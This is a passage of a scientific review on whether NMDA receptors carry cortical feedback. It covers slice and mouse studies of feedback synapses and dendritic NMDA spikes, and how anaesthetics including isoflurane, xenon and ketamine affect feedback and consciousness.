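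A fairly simple experiment could help to tell these explanations apart. One could raise a V1 neuron's firing by a purely feedforward change, such as a small increase in the contrast of the lines in its receptive field, chosen to add as many spikes as a figure does at the same late stage of the response. If APV shrinks this increase in firing as much as it shrinks figure-ground modulation, amplification is enough to explain the drug's effect. If APV leaves the increase unchanged, feedback must be reaching the neuron by a route that depends more on NMDA receptors than feedforward input does.

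## Feedback synapses and dendrites studied in slices and in mice

Slices of brain tissue allow a more direct test than the drug experiments in monkeys, which could not isolate feedback synapses. Researchers can make the axons of a single pathway fire and measure how much of the resulting current passes through NMDA and AMPA receptors. If feedback synapses are richer in NMDA receptors than feedforward ones, NMDA receptors should carry a larger share of the current when feedback axons fire. Nearly all of this work uses mice and rats. In the visual system, it mostly concerns V1 and the lateromedial area (LM), a higher visual area that researchers often treat as the rodent counterpart of V2.

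### Making one pathway fire

A slice of cortex a few tenths of a millimetre thick survives for hours in oxygenated fluid. The experimenter seals a glass pipette onto one neuron, holds its voltage at a chosen level and records the current that flows when its inputs fire. Early experimenters triggered feedback inputs with an electrode in the area that sends them, but an electrode excites whatever lies near its tip. LM, for instance, contains the ends of axons from V1. A shock there can send spikes backwards along these axons to V1, where their side branches excite the recorded neuron.

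Optogenetics, the use of light to control genetically altered neurons, avoids this problem. The experimenter injects LM with a virus that makes neurons there produce channelrhodopsin, a light-sensitive channel that spreads into their axons. In a slice that contains V1 but not LM, the LM axons are cut off from their cell bodies but still release glutamate when illuminated, while other axons do not respond to the light.

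Experimenters use the magnesium block to separate AMPA and NMDA currents. *Dendritic NMDA receptors in parvalbumin neurons enable strong and stable neuronal assemblies* reports measurements of both currents at hippocampal synapses where pyramidal neurons (the main excitatory cells) excite nearby inhibitory neurons. The researchers measured the AMPA current at −60 mV, where magnesium plugs most NMDA channels. They then held the neuron at +60 mV, blocked the AMPA receptors with a drug, and measured the remaining current. The peak NMDA current was 0.7 times the peak AMPA current, but the NMDA current lasted so much longer that it carried 2.7 times as much charge.

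This ratio reflects how many working receptors a synapse has, not how much current they normally pass. By the Jahr and Stevens formula, magnesium blocks about 92% of the channels at −60 mV and under 1% at +60 mV. A peak ratio of 0.7 would therefore shrink to about 0.06 in a neuron at −60 mV.

### Feedforward and feedback synapses compared

Domenici, Harding and Burkhalter (1995), in *Patterns of synaptic activity in forward and feedback pathways*, stimulated V1 and LM electrically in rat slices to find which layers the input reached. Feedforward axons excited all layers of LM, including layer 4. Feedback axons mostly avoided layer 4 of V1, as they do in macaques. Kynurenic acid blocked transmission in both directions, but because it blocks both AMPA and NMDA receptors, this result shows only that both pathways use glutamate.

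Their timing measurements are more informative. Feedback responses started and peaked slightly later than feedforward responses, but the difference was not statistically significant. A pathway that worked mainly through NMDA receptors should have been noticeably slower, or nearly silent, so AMPA receptors probably start the response in both directions.

Andreas Burkhalter's group later recorded from single neurons in mouse slices and again found similar excitation in the feedforward and feedback pathways. In *Experience-dependent development of feedforward and feedback circuits*, the two pathways developed equally strong synapses on pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3. In *Differential depression of inhibitory synaptic responses*, excitatory currents weakened in the same way in both pathways when the axons fired repeatedly. These results don't establish the mix of receptors, because two synapses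 can be equally strong with different mixes, and weakening during a burst often reflects how much glutamate the axon has left to release.

In 2011, Roberto De Pasquale and Murray Sherman studied connections between V1 and V2 in mouse brain slices and found the same two types of excitatory connection in both directions. One type produces large responses that weaken with repetition, and acts only through receptors that are themselves channels, such as AMPA and NMDA receptors. The other produces small responses that grow with repetition, and also activates metabotropic glutamate receptors, which have no channel of their own and work through slower chemical signals in the cell. The similarity between the two directions is evidence against the idea that direction determines which receptors a connection uses.

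The best evidence that feedback and feedforward synapses differ comes from brain areas that process smell. *Hierarchical organization of long-range circuits in the olfactory cortices* describes recordings in three connected areas, which are, from lowest to highest in the hierarchy, the anterior piriform cortex, the posterior piriform cortex and the lateral entorhinal cortex. The researchers used light to activate the axons from one area at a time. Feedback connections from either of the higher areas to the anterior piriform cortex had a higher ratio of NMDA to AMPA current than feedforward connections from the posterior piriform to the entorhinal cortex.

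When the researchers activated axons from the anterior piriform cortex itself, the ratio was similar in all three areas. This makes it more likely that the source of the input affects the ratio, and less likely that neurons in the anterior piriform cortex have a high ratio at all their synapses.

A high NMDA-to-AMPA ratio can mean more NMDA receptors or fewer AMPA receptors. *NMDA Receptors Enhance the Fidelity of Synaptic Integration* reports that most synapses have roughly ten NMDA receptors, while the AMPA conductance varies from zero to more than 1.5 nanosiemens. The olfactory researchers interpret their result as a sign that feedback synapses tend to be "silent", with NMDA receptors but little or no AMPA current. Such a synapse would affect only neurons that other inputs had already depolarised, as the hypothesis expects of feedback, but the cause would be a shortage of AMPA receptors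 rather than extra NMDA receptors.

The ratio also depends on where on the neuron a synapse is. *Layer-specific distribution and expression pattern of AMPA- and NMDA-type glutamate receptors* reports electron microscopy of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. In layer 4, synapses on spines (the small knobs that receive most excitatory input) had an AMPA-to-NMDA ratio of 1.46, compared with 0.72 for synapses on the dendrite's shaft. Spine synapses in layer 5 had almost the same ratio as those in layer 4. Two pathways could therefore have different average ratios just because they contact different parts of neurons.

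Even the latest work seems to lack comparable measurements for feedback and feedforward synapses in visual cortex. In *Direct cortical feedforward and feedback pathways differentially shape visual responses*, Vasile, Oude Lohuis and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions between V1 and another higher area in mice. They found that feedforward activity was associated with stronger additive changes in a neuron's response, and feedback activity with stronger multiplicative ones. One would expect multiplicative changes if NMDA receptors amplify an existing response, but the experiment measured neural activity, not receptors, and circuits can multiply in other ways.

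Feedforward and feedback pathways do differ in how they engage inhibition. *Distinct balance of excitation and inhibition* (2013) reports that in mice, both pathways directly excite pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 and recruit inhibitory neurons that oppose this excitation. Petro, Vizioli and Muckli (2014), in *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex*, explain that feedforward axons depolarise one class of inhibitory neuron much more than they do pyramidal neurons, whereas feedback depolarises both about equally. According to *Distinct organization of two cortico-cortical feedback pathways*, feedback from LM to V1 preferentially activates a different class, the somatostatin neurons, many of which inhibit dendrites. The hippocampal recordings show that synapses on inhibitory neurons can carry large NMDA currents, so an NMDA antagonist could weaken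 the inhibition that feedback recruits, as ifenprodil may have done in monkeys.

### How a dendrite produces an NMDA spike

The same receptors can have very different effects depending on where the synapse is. A pyramidal neuron has short basal dendrites around its cell body and a long apical dendrite that rises towards the surface of the cortex and divides into a tuft of thin branches in layer 1. Many feedback axons end in layer 1. A 2026 review, *Apical integration theory provides a neural basis for understanding disorganization and consciousness*, estimates that 90% of the input to this layer comes from distant cortical regions.

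A synapse on the tuft of a layer 5 neuron is at a disadvantage, because most of its current leaks away before it reaches the cell body, where the neuron generates its spikes. But if several synapses on the same branch are active together, they can set off an NMDA spike:

1. Glutamate opens AMPA receptors at neighbouring synapses. The branch is thin, so even a small current depolarises it a good deal.
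2. The depolarisation drives magnesium out of nearby NMDA channels that have glutamate bound to them.
3. Current through those channels depolarises the branch further, which frees more channels.
4. The voltage climbs until it approaches 0 mV, where the driving force runs out. It stays high for tens of milliseconds or more, until the NMDA channels close.

Ordinary spikes travel along an axon because each stretch of membrane triggers the next. An NMDA spike stays local because NMDA receptors beyond the active synapses have no glutamate bound to them, so they can't open however much the voltage rises.

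A rough calculation shows why it matters that the synapses share a branch. Treat the branch as a single compartment that rests at −70 mV, and suppose that each active group of synapses opens an NMDA conductance equal to the branch's own leak. With n groups active, the voltage settles where the inward and outward currents balance:

n · B(V) · (0 − V) = V + 70

B(V) is the unblocked fraction from the Jahr and Stevens formula. The last column of the table shows the same branch with only AMPA receptors, their conductance chosen so that one AMPA group has the same effect as one NMDA group.

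| Active groups on the branch | Depolarisation with NMDA receptors | Depolarisation with AMPA receptors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 mV | 4 mV |
| 2 | 9 mV | 7 mV |
| 3 | 23 mV | 10 mV |
| 4 | 43 mV | 13 mV |

Four groups of inputs depolarise a branch by 43 mV when they all share it, but depolarise each branch by only 4 mV when they are spread across four. With AMPA receptors, inputs on the same branch weaken each other's effect, because each one reduces the driving force for the rest.

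NMDA spikes can in turn help trigger a calcium spike, a larger event that starts near the top of the apical trunk and involves a different kind of channel. Petro and colleagues describe how a calcium spike can turn a single output spike into a burst of two to four spikes within 10 ms. According to the 2026 review, apical input normally has little effect on firing unless the basal dendrites also receive input, but even weak apical input can strengthen the output considerably if the two arrive within about 30 ms of each other. Such a neuron could combine feedback with feedforward input without special receptors at its feedback synapses.

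Feedforward axons share this arrangement. *Laminar-specific cortico-cortical loops in mouse visual cortex* reports that feedforward and feedback axons both favour layer 5 neurons that project back to the area the axons came from, often through synapses on the apical dendrites. Feedback also reaches basal dendrites, whose thin branches can produce NMDA spikes too.

### Feedback and active dendrites in mouse V1

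The mechanism works in slices, but an intact brain might never activate enough neighbouring synapses at once. Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues looked for it in living mice in *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* (2023). They made neurons in LM sensitive to light so they could activate chosen cells with a laser, and filled neurons in V1 with a protein that glows when calcium enters.

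Activating a group of 6 to 14 LM neurons changed responses in the cell bodies of only about three detectable V1 neurons on average, raising some and lowering others. Responses were more likely to fall in V1 neurons whose receptive fields matched those of the LM group and more likely to rise in neurons with receptive fields further away, though the two sets overlapped a lot.

If feedback mostly excites V1 neurons from outside their receptive fields, stimuli in the surround should be best at activating the tuft. The team imaged 24 tuft branches of layer 5 neurons and saw 50 local events in 13 of the branches. In each event, at least two spines and a short stretch of the branch lit up while the part nearer the cell body stayed dark. The events averaged about 11 micrometres long, similar to NMDA spikes that other researchers had identified with drugs in slices. The events were most frequent when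 a grating filled the screen except for the neuron's receptive field, and almost none occurred when the grating was confined to the receptive field.

To find out whether feedback could cause such events, the researchers activated LM neurons while they watched the tufts. Activating whole clusters in LM lowered the average calcium signal in V1 dendrites. They then searched for individual connections and found 34 spines on 26 neurons that responded reliably when particular targets in LM were activated. In 4 of those neurons, activating LM also set off local events like those visual stimuli had produced, on one to five trials per neuron. More commonly, the feedback boosted existing activity. Calcium signals in the branch with the responding spine rose by about 11% relative to another part of the same neuron, even at points some 10 micrometres from the spine.

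So feedback from LM can engage active dendrites in V1, at least occasionally. The evidence for NMDA receptors being responsible is weaker, because it depends on the size and shape of the events. Fişek and colleagues say the events are consistent with NMDA spikes but could also involve other dendritic spikes or calcium released from stores inside the cell. It is also unclear how often natural feedback triggers them. Four neurons is a small number, and the main effect of activating LM in clusters was suppression.

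Brandalise, Chéreau and colleagues (2025) obtained more direct electrical evidence from a different pathway. In *Thalamocortical feedback selectively controls pyramidal neuron excitability*, they recorded from apical dendrites in slices of mouse somatosensory cortex. Axons from the posteromedial nucleus, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the cortex, cooperated with other inputs to produce NMDA spikes. Feedback from higher cortical areas is therefore not the only input that can take part in NMDA spikes.

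### Mice that detect a moving whisker

Experiments on touch have tested whether late activity and apical dendrites affect what an animal detects. In one, mice learned to lick for a reward when a brief magnetic pulse moved a single whisker. Neurons in the part of somatosensory cortex that serves the whisker responded within 50 ms, and this early response was the same whether or not the mouse then licked. Between 50 and 400 ms, the neurons were more depolarised on trials when the mouse detected the movement. When the researchers used light to silence the cortex during this late period, the mice detected the movement less often. Supèr's group found a similar pattern in monkeys, whose late V1 activity was missing when they overlooked a figure, but the mouse experiment also provides evidence that late activity contributes to detection.

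The mice also did worse after an injection of CNQX and APV into the same patch of cortex. This mixture blocks AMPA receptors as well as NMDA receptors and so removes most excitation, which means the result does not show that detection needs NMDA receptors in particular, though people sometimes read it that way. Even a selective effect of NMDA antagonists on the late response would not have been evidence of feedback. In the same region of rodent cortex, NMDA receptors contribute strongly to the late phase of the response in layers 2 and 3 to input from layer 4, which is a feedforward connection. This supports the timing explanation of the monkey results, according to which late activity depends on NMDA receptors at every type of synapse.

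In *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception* (2016), Naoya Takahashi and colleagues imaged calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons while mice detected whisker movements close to the limit of what they could feel. Dendritic signals were stronger when the mice detected the movement. When the researchers suppressed the dendrites, mice needed a stronger movement to respond. When they activated the dendrites with light, mice responded to weaker movements, but also responded more often when the whisker had not moved.

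Some theorists believe the false alarms occurred because the mice felt a movement that never happened. If so, apical activity would be very close to conscious experience. But the stimulation might instead have made the neurons fire more, and the mice may have learned to lick whenever that part of the cortex was active enough. We can't tell from the licking which explanation is right, just as we can't from a monkey's eye movement.

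The manipulations also acted on the whole dendrite, and calcium in the apical dendrite reflects calcium spikes as well as NMDA spikes. The experiment therefore does not show that NMDA receptors were needed or that the relevant input was cortical feedback. In related work on mice that used their whiskers to locate objects, large calcium signals throughout the tuft required both whisker input and motor cortex activity. This makes long-range cortical input a good candidate for the relevant input, though motor cortex is not the kind of higher sensory area that matters to Lamme.

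The whisker and V1 results are also hard to combine because the main findings come from different classes of layer 5 neuron. One class projects to other cortical areas and the other to structures below the cortex. *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception* (Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues, 2020) compared the two and found that dendritic activity was tied to detection mainly in the neurons that project below the cortex. Fişek and colleagues found that LM feedback produced local dendritic events in the neurons that project to other cortical areas.

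### Synapse or dendrite

In rodents, the evidence favours the dendrite, rather than the synapse, as the source of any special role for NMDA receptors in feedback. Feedforward and feedback synapses in visual cortex look similar in most measured respects, and the one clear difference in NMDA-to-AMPA ratio comes from olfactory cortex. Feedback is known to reach thin apical branches, where an ordinary mix of receptors would be enough to produce NMDA spikes. The two explanations are compatible, because silent synapses on a tuft would depend on their neighbours even more than ordinary ones do, and nobody has ruled out silent synapses in V1.

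A model neuron that adds all its inputs at a single point cannot produce an NMDA spike, even with perfectly accurate receptor kinetics, because it has no branches for the inputs to share. If NMDA spikes matter, an emulation would also have to record which synapses are neighbours.

It is less clear whether any of this explains figure-ground modulation in monkeys. The anatomy is compatible, since according to Petro and colleagues most feedback to macaque V1 comes from V2, through axons that branch in layers 1, 2 and 5. But the experiment that linked NMDA receptors to figure-ground modulation used APV injections at the border of layers 4 and 5, well below the tufts. If the modulation came from NMDA spikes in layer 1, the APV should not have reached them easily. Perhaps it diffused far enough, or perhaps the important synapses were on dendrites in layer 5, where some feedback also ends.

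The mouse events also differed from figure-ground modulation in that they were most common when the receptive field was empty, while figure-ground modulation adds firing to neurons that already have lines in their receptive fields. The boosting of ongoing activity is a closer parallel, since it occurred with and without visual stimulation. A stronger test would be to image V1 tufts in awake monkeys that see the same texture as figure and as background, and then apply an NMDA antagonist to layer 1 alone.

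## What anaesthetics do to feedback

There is fairly good evidence that anaesthetics suppress feedback more than the feedforward sweep, but much weaker evidence that they do so by blocking NMDA receptors. A common argument relies on both claims to explain how anaesthetics take away consciousness. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a drug can weaken feedback without acting on NMDA receptors.

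### Figure-ground modulation under isoflurane

Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998), in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, recorded from electrodes implanted in V1 of monkeys viewing textured figures, first while the animals were awake and then under anaesthesia. The figures differed from the background in either line orientation or direction of motion. Under anaesthesia, figure-ground modulation disappeared, but the neurons kept their tuning to orientation and motion.

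The anaesthetic was isoflurane, an inhaled gas, according to *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* (2020), a study of area V4. The monkeys in the V4 study instead received fentanyl, which relieves pain without taking away consciousness, and their V4 neurons showed weak figure-ground modulation, starting at about 79 ms. The signal was absent in unconscious animals and present in probably conscious ones, but the recordings came from different areas, so the difference might not be due to the drugs.

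Other influences from outside the receptive field survive anaesthesia. Nothdurft, Gallant and Van Essen (1999) recorded from 146 V1 cells in anaesthetised macaques and found that surrounding a line with texture reduced the response to it by 42% on average. Some signals that researchers once tied closely to perception also survive. When each eye is shown a different picture, a person usually sees only one of them at a time. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, used a flash to control which picture was suppressed, and found a small drop in V1's response to that picture in both awake and anaesthetised macaques. *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* (2026) reports strong suppression of this kind across 127 cells in mice under isoflurane and xylazine.

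These surviving effects probably come from inhibition and horizontal connections within V1. That is a slight problem for recurrent processing theory, because Lamme counts horizontal connections as part of recurrent processing. If horizontal interactions continue in an unconscious animal, they are not enough for consciousness, and the theory has to rely more on feedback or on how widely the recurrent activity spreads.

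### Sounds and flashes in the auditory cortex

Figure-ground modulation is only an indirect measure of feedback. *Preferential effect of isoflurane on top-down vs. bottom-up pathways in sensory cortex* (Raz, Grady and colleagues, 2014) compared two inputs to one piece of cortex more directly. The team implanted electrodes in the auditory cortex of ten rats, played tones and flashed a light. Signals from the tones reach the middle layers through the auditory thalamus in about 12 ms. Auditory cortex responds weakly to light after about 50 ms, mostly in other layers, through fibres from higher cortical areas and from less specific parts of the thalamus. The team called these fibres top-down.

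The table gives the median size of each response, measured as the current flowing into neurons and expressed as a percentage of its size without the drug.

| Isoflurane | State of the rats | Response to tones | Response to flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Active and responsive | 113% | 2% |
| 0.8–0.9% | Just unable to right themselves | 184% | 1% |
| 1.6% | Surgical anaesthesia | 191% | 609% |

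At the two lower doses, isoflurane nearly abolished the median response to flashes but left the response to tones intact or larger. Responses to flashes varied, however. At 0.4%, their upper quartile was 62%, so some survived fairly well. The measure also excluded currents too small to distinguish from the background, so a response could score zero without having vanished. At 1.6%, the selectivity disappeared. The cortex alternated between long silences and bursts of activity, and flashes triggered bursts even more often than tones did.

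The result at 0.4% makes it harder to tie the loss of top-down signals to the loss of consciousness, because those rats were still awake. Perhaps a rat can stay conscious without visual input to its auditory cortex, and losing feedback within the visual system would matter more. If so, the experiment measured the wrong signal to test the link between feedback and consciousness.

Raz and colleagues also stimulated the two kinds of fibre electrically in slices of mouse brain, to find out whether isoflurane acts in auditory cortex itself or only on the areas that send it signals. Isoflurane weakened both inputs at a concentration comparable to the one that had just made the rats lose their footing. It weakened input from the cortical and less specific thalamic fibres far more, so at least part of the selectivity arises within auditory cortex.

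### How a drug can weaken feedback without blocking NMDA receptors

Isoflurane reduces how much glutamate a neuron releases, which affects AMPA and NMDA currents alike. Wang, Eguchi and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Dependent Block of Excitatory Neurotransmission by Isoflurane via Dual Presynaptic Mechanisms*, showed this at a very large synapse in the rat brainstem where researchers can record from both sides. Isoflurane at 3%, about twice the usual surgical dose, cut the response to a spike by nearly half. The small responses to spontaneously released packets of glutamate did not change, so the receiving side was working normally. On the sending side, less calcium entered the axon terminal when a spike arrived, and during prolonged activity the machinery that releases glutamate also worked less well.

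The second fault makes isoflurane more disruptive when spikes come in quick succession. In living mice, the team used flashes of light to activate neurons in motor cortex and recorded from the neurons in somatosensory cortex that those neurons excited. Isoflurane interfered more with this transmission when the flashes came twice a second than once every five seconds.

A drug that weakened every synapse equally would still damage recurrent processing more than the feedforward sweep, because recurrent signals pass through more synapses and build on one another. Suppose that the sweep gives a V1 neuron one unit of drive, and that each trip up to a higher area and back returns a fraction g of what went up. The total drive is

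1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

If g is 0.8, the total is 5 units, of which 4 are recurrent. If a drug then weakens all synapses by 20%, the sweep provides 0.8 units. A round trip crosses at least two synapses, so g falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and the total falls to 0.8/(1 − 0.51), or about 1.6. The sweep loses 20% of its strength, while the recurrent part loses 79%. With a weaker loop, where g starts at 0.3, the recurrent part still loses more than half.

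This could explain why so many anaesthetics seem to affect feedback first. It doesn't fully explain the slice results, because the experimenters stimulated both inputs directly and still found the difference. Some property of the synapses, or of the neurons that receive them, probably contributes too.

One such property is the connection between a pyramidal neuron's apical dendrite and its cell body. In *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum (2020) made the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons in mice sensitive to light, then used light to depolarise their far ends directly. This made the cell bodies fire strongly in awake mice, but the firing disappeared under each of three anaesthetics. If feedback arrives mainly on apical dendrites, an anaesthetised neuron would receive it but could not pass it on, while feedforward input nearer the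 cell body would still get through.

Light depolarised the dendrite without feedback synapses, so a block of NMDA receptors at those synapses cannot explain the failure. Suzuki and Larkum reproduced the uncoupling in awake mice by blocking metabotropic glutamate receptors or receptors for acetylcholine, a transmitter that keeps the cortex aroused. Silencing the higher-order thalamus, which exchanges signals with the cortex, had the same effect. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026), a review of anaesthetic mechanisms, therefore treats the coupling as a property of a wider circuit between cortex and thalamus. NMDA spikes could still help start a natural signal in the dendrite, but Suzuki and Larkum's experiment did not test that.

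### What the drugs act on

The five anaesthetics discussed most often in this debate have different main targets. GABA-A receptors, which appear in three of the rows below, are the channels through which the transmitter GABA quickly inhibits neurons.

| Anaesthetic | Main known actions | Chiefly an NMDA antagonist? |
|---|---|---|
| Isoflurane | Strengthens inhibition through GABA-A receptors, reduces glutamate release | No |
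| Sevoflurane | Strengthens inhibition through GABA-A receptors, affects background potassium channels | No |
| Propofol | Strengthens inhibition through GABA-A receptors | No |
| Xenon | Blocks NMDA receptors, increases current through certain potassium channels | Partly |
| Ketamine | Blocks NMDA receptors | Yes |

Every drug in the table has more than one target. Isoflurane also inhibits NMDA receptors to some extent, and both propofol and ketamine act on several other channels. A drug's effect on isolated receptors can also differ from its effect on a circuit. Kordas describes an experiment in mouse visual cortex in which 1.2% isoflurane actually reduced GABA transmission. It also reduced glutamate transmission onto inhibitory neurons but mostly spared transmission onto pyramidal cells.

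Lamme's 1998 experiment is weak evidence about which receptors figure-ground modulation depends on. The modulation was lost under isoflurane, which is compatible with an NMDA mechanism, but isoflurane could also have removed it by increasing inhibition, reducing glutamate release or uncoupling dendrites.

An anaesthetic can interfere with sustained activity inside a single neuron, as Fleiner, Kolnier and colleagues showed in slices of rat prefrontal cortex (*Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials*, 2025). They noted that a slice lacks the arousing input it would get in a waking brain and may be closer to a coma. To imitate part of that input, they added muscarine, which activates one family of acetylcholine receptors. After a burst of seven spikes, pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 then often stayed depolarised and kept firing for seconds. Such plateau potentials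 could help keep a recurrent signal going.

The researchers soaked slices in an anaesthetic for two hours before recording. Propofol at 3 micromolar, a little above the level they estimate for an anaesthetised brain, significantly reduced the firing. Ketamine at 20 micromolar did not, and the plateaus looked larger, though that difference could be chance. Ketamine suppressed the plateaus only at 100 micromolar. In some experiments the fluid already contained APV, the NMDA antagonist from the monkey studies, and blockers of AMPA and GABA-A receptors, and the plateaus were no different. So these plateaus do not need NMDA receptors, and the high dose of ketamine probably suppressed them through some other target.

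### Flohr's theory

The German neurobiologist Hans Flohr proposed in the 1990s that NMDA receptors are nevertheless what all general anaesthetics have in common. In *An information-processing theory of anesthesia*, Flohr argues as follows:

1. A state is conscious when the brain forms a short-lived, higher-order representation of itself. Consciousness disappears if and only if the rate of representational activity drops below a threshold.
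2. Groups of neurons that fire together, called cell assemblies, carry these representations.
3. NMDA receptors are involved in forming the assemblies, and how active the receptors are determines how quickly new assemblies appear.
4. All general anaesthetics affect the NMDA system, directly or indirectly.

Unlike Flohr's theory, Lamme's recurrent processing theory doesn't require the brain to represent itself. Someone who accepts it could still adopt Flohr's last two points by replacing the self-representations with feedback.

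Propofol can reduce NMDA current indirectly, without acting on the receptor, because inhibition keeps neurons away from the voltages at which magnesium leaves the channel. If an anaesthetic lowers a neuron's voltage from −55 mV to −65 mV, the unblocked fraction drops from about 10.5% to 6% by the Jahr and Stevens formula. Even with the larger driving force, the NMDA current falls by a third, while the current through the same number of open AMPA channels rises by 18%. The lower voltage also takes the neuron further from firing, whichever receptors it has.

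On this reading the theory is hard to refute, since almost any drug that quietens the cortex will reduce NMDA currents. One way to test whether the loss of NMDA current causes the unconsciousness or merely accompanies it is to restore the current and see what returns. Kordas describes an experiment of roughly this kind in the part of the rat thalamus that relays signals from the whiskers. High concentrations of isoflurane turned the neurons' sustained responses into brief ones. Applying an NMDA agonist beside the neurons brought the sustained responses back in most of them, but so did an AMPA agonist and a drug that blocks GABA-A receptors. The neurons needed more excitation or less inhibition, and the excitation didn't have to come through NMDA receptors.

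Flohr's theory also makes the firmer prediction that, if anaesthetics work by disabling NMDA-dependent processes, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors directly should be among the most reliable ways to abolish experience. Ketamine is such a drug, so it is the obvious test.

### Dreaming under ketamine

Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, anaesthetised 18 healthy volunteers, six with each drug, until they no longer responded to any stimulus. They then measured how the cortex reacted to a magnetic pulse through the skull and, after the volunteers woke, asked them what they had experienced.

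The pulse briefly activates a patch of cortex, and electrodes on the scalp pick up the activity that follows. The researchers used 150 to 200 pulses to work out which parts of the cortex became active at each moment, and recorded this as a grid of ones and zeros. They then calculated how far a computer could compress the grid. A response that stays in one place or looks the same everywhere compresses well. The resulting measure, the perturbational complexity index, is high only when the response spreads widely and differs from place to place.

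| Drug | Mean complexity awake | Mean complexity under the drug | Volunteers who reported experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 of 6 |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0 of 6 |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 | 6 of 6 |

Under propofol the response faded near where it started. Under xenon it spread across the cortex as one large, uniform wave. Under ketamine it moved between distant areas much as it does in waking. The lowest score under ketamine (0.35) was higher than the highest under propofol or xenon (0.30). All six people given ketamine described long, vivid dreams that had a story, were full of images and emotion, and were unrelated to the room they were in. One person given xenon had a vague impression of having felt something just before waking.

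Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019), in *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness*, later compared the same three drugs by measuring how steeply the strength of the brain's spontaneous electrical activity falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. The overall slope under ketamine resembled that of wakefulness, although ketamine flattened the slope at high frequencies. Across the drugs, the slope agreed closely with the complexity index.

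Ketamine and xenon both block NMDA receptors, but people dreamed under ketamine and apparently had no experience at all under xenon, so the difference must come from something else the drugs do. Sarasso and colleagues point to potassium channels. Xenon strongly increases the flow of potassium out of neurons, which may make the whole cortex alternate between activity and silence as it does in deep sleep. Ketamine does not have this effect, and it raises the level of acetylcholine in the cortex, as happens in the sleep stage when people dream most. If that explanation is right, xenon's effect on consciousness is not evidence for an NMDA account either.

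### How a defender of the NMDA account could reply

Sarasso and colleagues doubt that the volunteers made up their dreams as they came round. Four of them did hallucinate at that stage, but those four could tell the long dream apart from the distortions at the end, and the volunteers gave the same accounts an hour later. The complexity measurements were also taken while the volunteers were unresponsive. It is harder to be sure about the people who reported nothing, since they may have had experiences and forgotten them. If they did, the effects of the three drugs would be more alike, but this would not show that ketamine removes consciousness.

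A better reply is that ketamine blocked only some of the NMDA receptors. The dream reports give this some support. Many lasting changes in synapses depend on NMDA receptors, so the volunteers may have needed working receptors to remember their dreams an hour later. If enough receptors were working to store a memory, perhaps enough were also working to carry feedback.

But partial blockade should noticeably weaken recurrent processing. Suppose NMDA receptors provide half of g in the loop above, where g is 0.8. A drug that blocks half of their current reduces g to 0.6, and the recurrent drive falls from 4 units to 1.5. Yet the complexity of the volunteers' responses hardly changed. This isn't a direct contradiction, since the index measures the variety of a response, not its strength, but the reply holds only if something keeps the loop working despite the loss.

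Ketamine might make up for the NMDA current it blocks by increasing activity elsewhere. Fleiner and colleagues mention the possibility that it acts partly by blocking NMDA receptors on inhibitory neurons, which would release the neurons they restrain and increase activity in the network. Evidence from living mice is mixed. According to Kordas, ketamine lowered the average activity of both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, but made some excitatory neurons more active and recruited the inhibitory somatostatin neurons. But if extra activity elsewhere can make up for missing NMDA current, then conscious experience needs enough excitation in the right circuits, and NMDA receptors are one of several sources of it.

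Raising the dose until the blockade is nearly complete would not settle the question. Kordas notes that deeper ketamine anaesthesia produces slower and less complex activity, but at those doses ketamine may also be acting on other targets. That seems to be how 100 micromolar ketamine affected the plateau potentials in Fleiner's slices. A cleaner test would compare ketamine with a more selective NMDA antagonist at doses that block the same share of receptors.

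NMDA receptors might be necessary for feedback to combine with signals from the eyes, while dream images form in some other way. This would fit the findings that people under ketamine lose contact with their surroundings and that NMDA antagonists weaken figure-ground modulation in monkeys. But recurrent processing theory is meant to cover all conscious experience. If people can have vivid visual dreams without much NMDA current, then on Lamme's view the recurrent processing behind those dreams must be able to use other receptors.

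The volunteers' results are strong evidence against the view that blocking NMDA receptors is enough to remove consciousness. They are weaker evidence against the narrower idea that NMDA receptors normally support feedback in V1, because Sarasso's team stimulated frontal and parietal cortex and did not show the volunteers a textured figure. Researchers can run that test with low doses of ketamine or of memantine, a milder NMDA antagonist, because people stay awake and can say what they see.

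### What different anaesthetics have in common

Yin, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction*, review evidence that anaesthetics with different molecular targets all disrupt communication between frontal and parietal cortex, and that feedback from front to back is disrupted most. They suggest that this disruption may be a common route to unconsciousness.

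Ketamine is a problem for that suggestion too. Sarasso and colleagues note that other researchers had found a selective loss of front-to-back connections under ketamine, at doses like the one that left their own volunteers dreaming. The loss may therefore explain why people stop responding to the world, but not why they stop having experiences. This fits fairly well with recurrent processing theory, which does not depend on the frontal lobes. But it also makes the many measurements of frontal feedback under anaesthesia weak evidence for the theory.

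Brain scans of rats suggest a different common effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Common functional mechanisms underlying dynamic brain network changes across five general anesthetics*, gave 57 rats propofol, isoflurane, ketamine, dexmedetomidine (a sedative), or a combination of isoflurane and dexmedetomidine, and measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. This correlation weakened between the cortex and deeper structures in all five groups, but mostly persisted within the cortex. The method could easily have missed a selective loss of cortical feedback, so the results are only weak evidence against one. The scanner took one image per second, far too slow to separate feedback from the feedforward sweep, and a correlation between two areas doesn't show which one influences the other.

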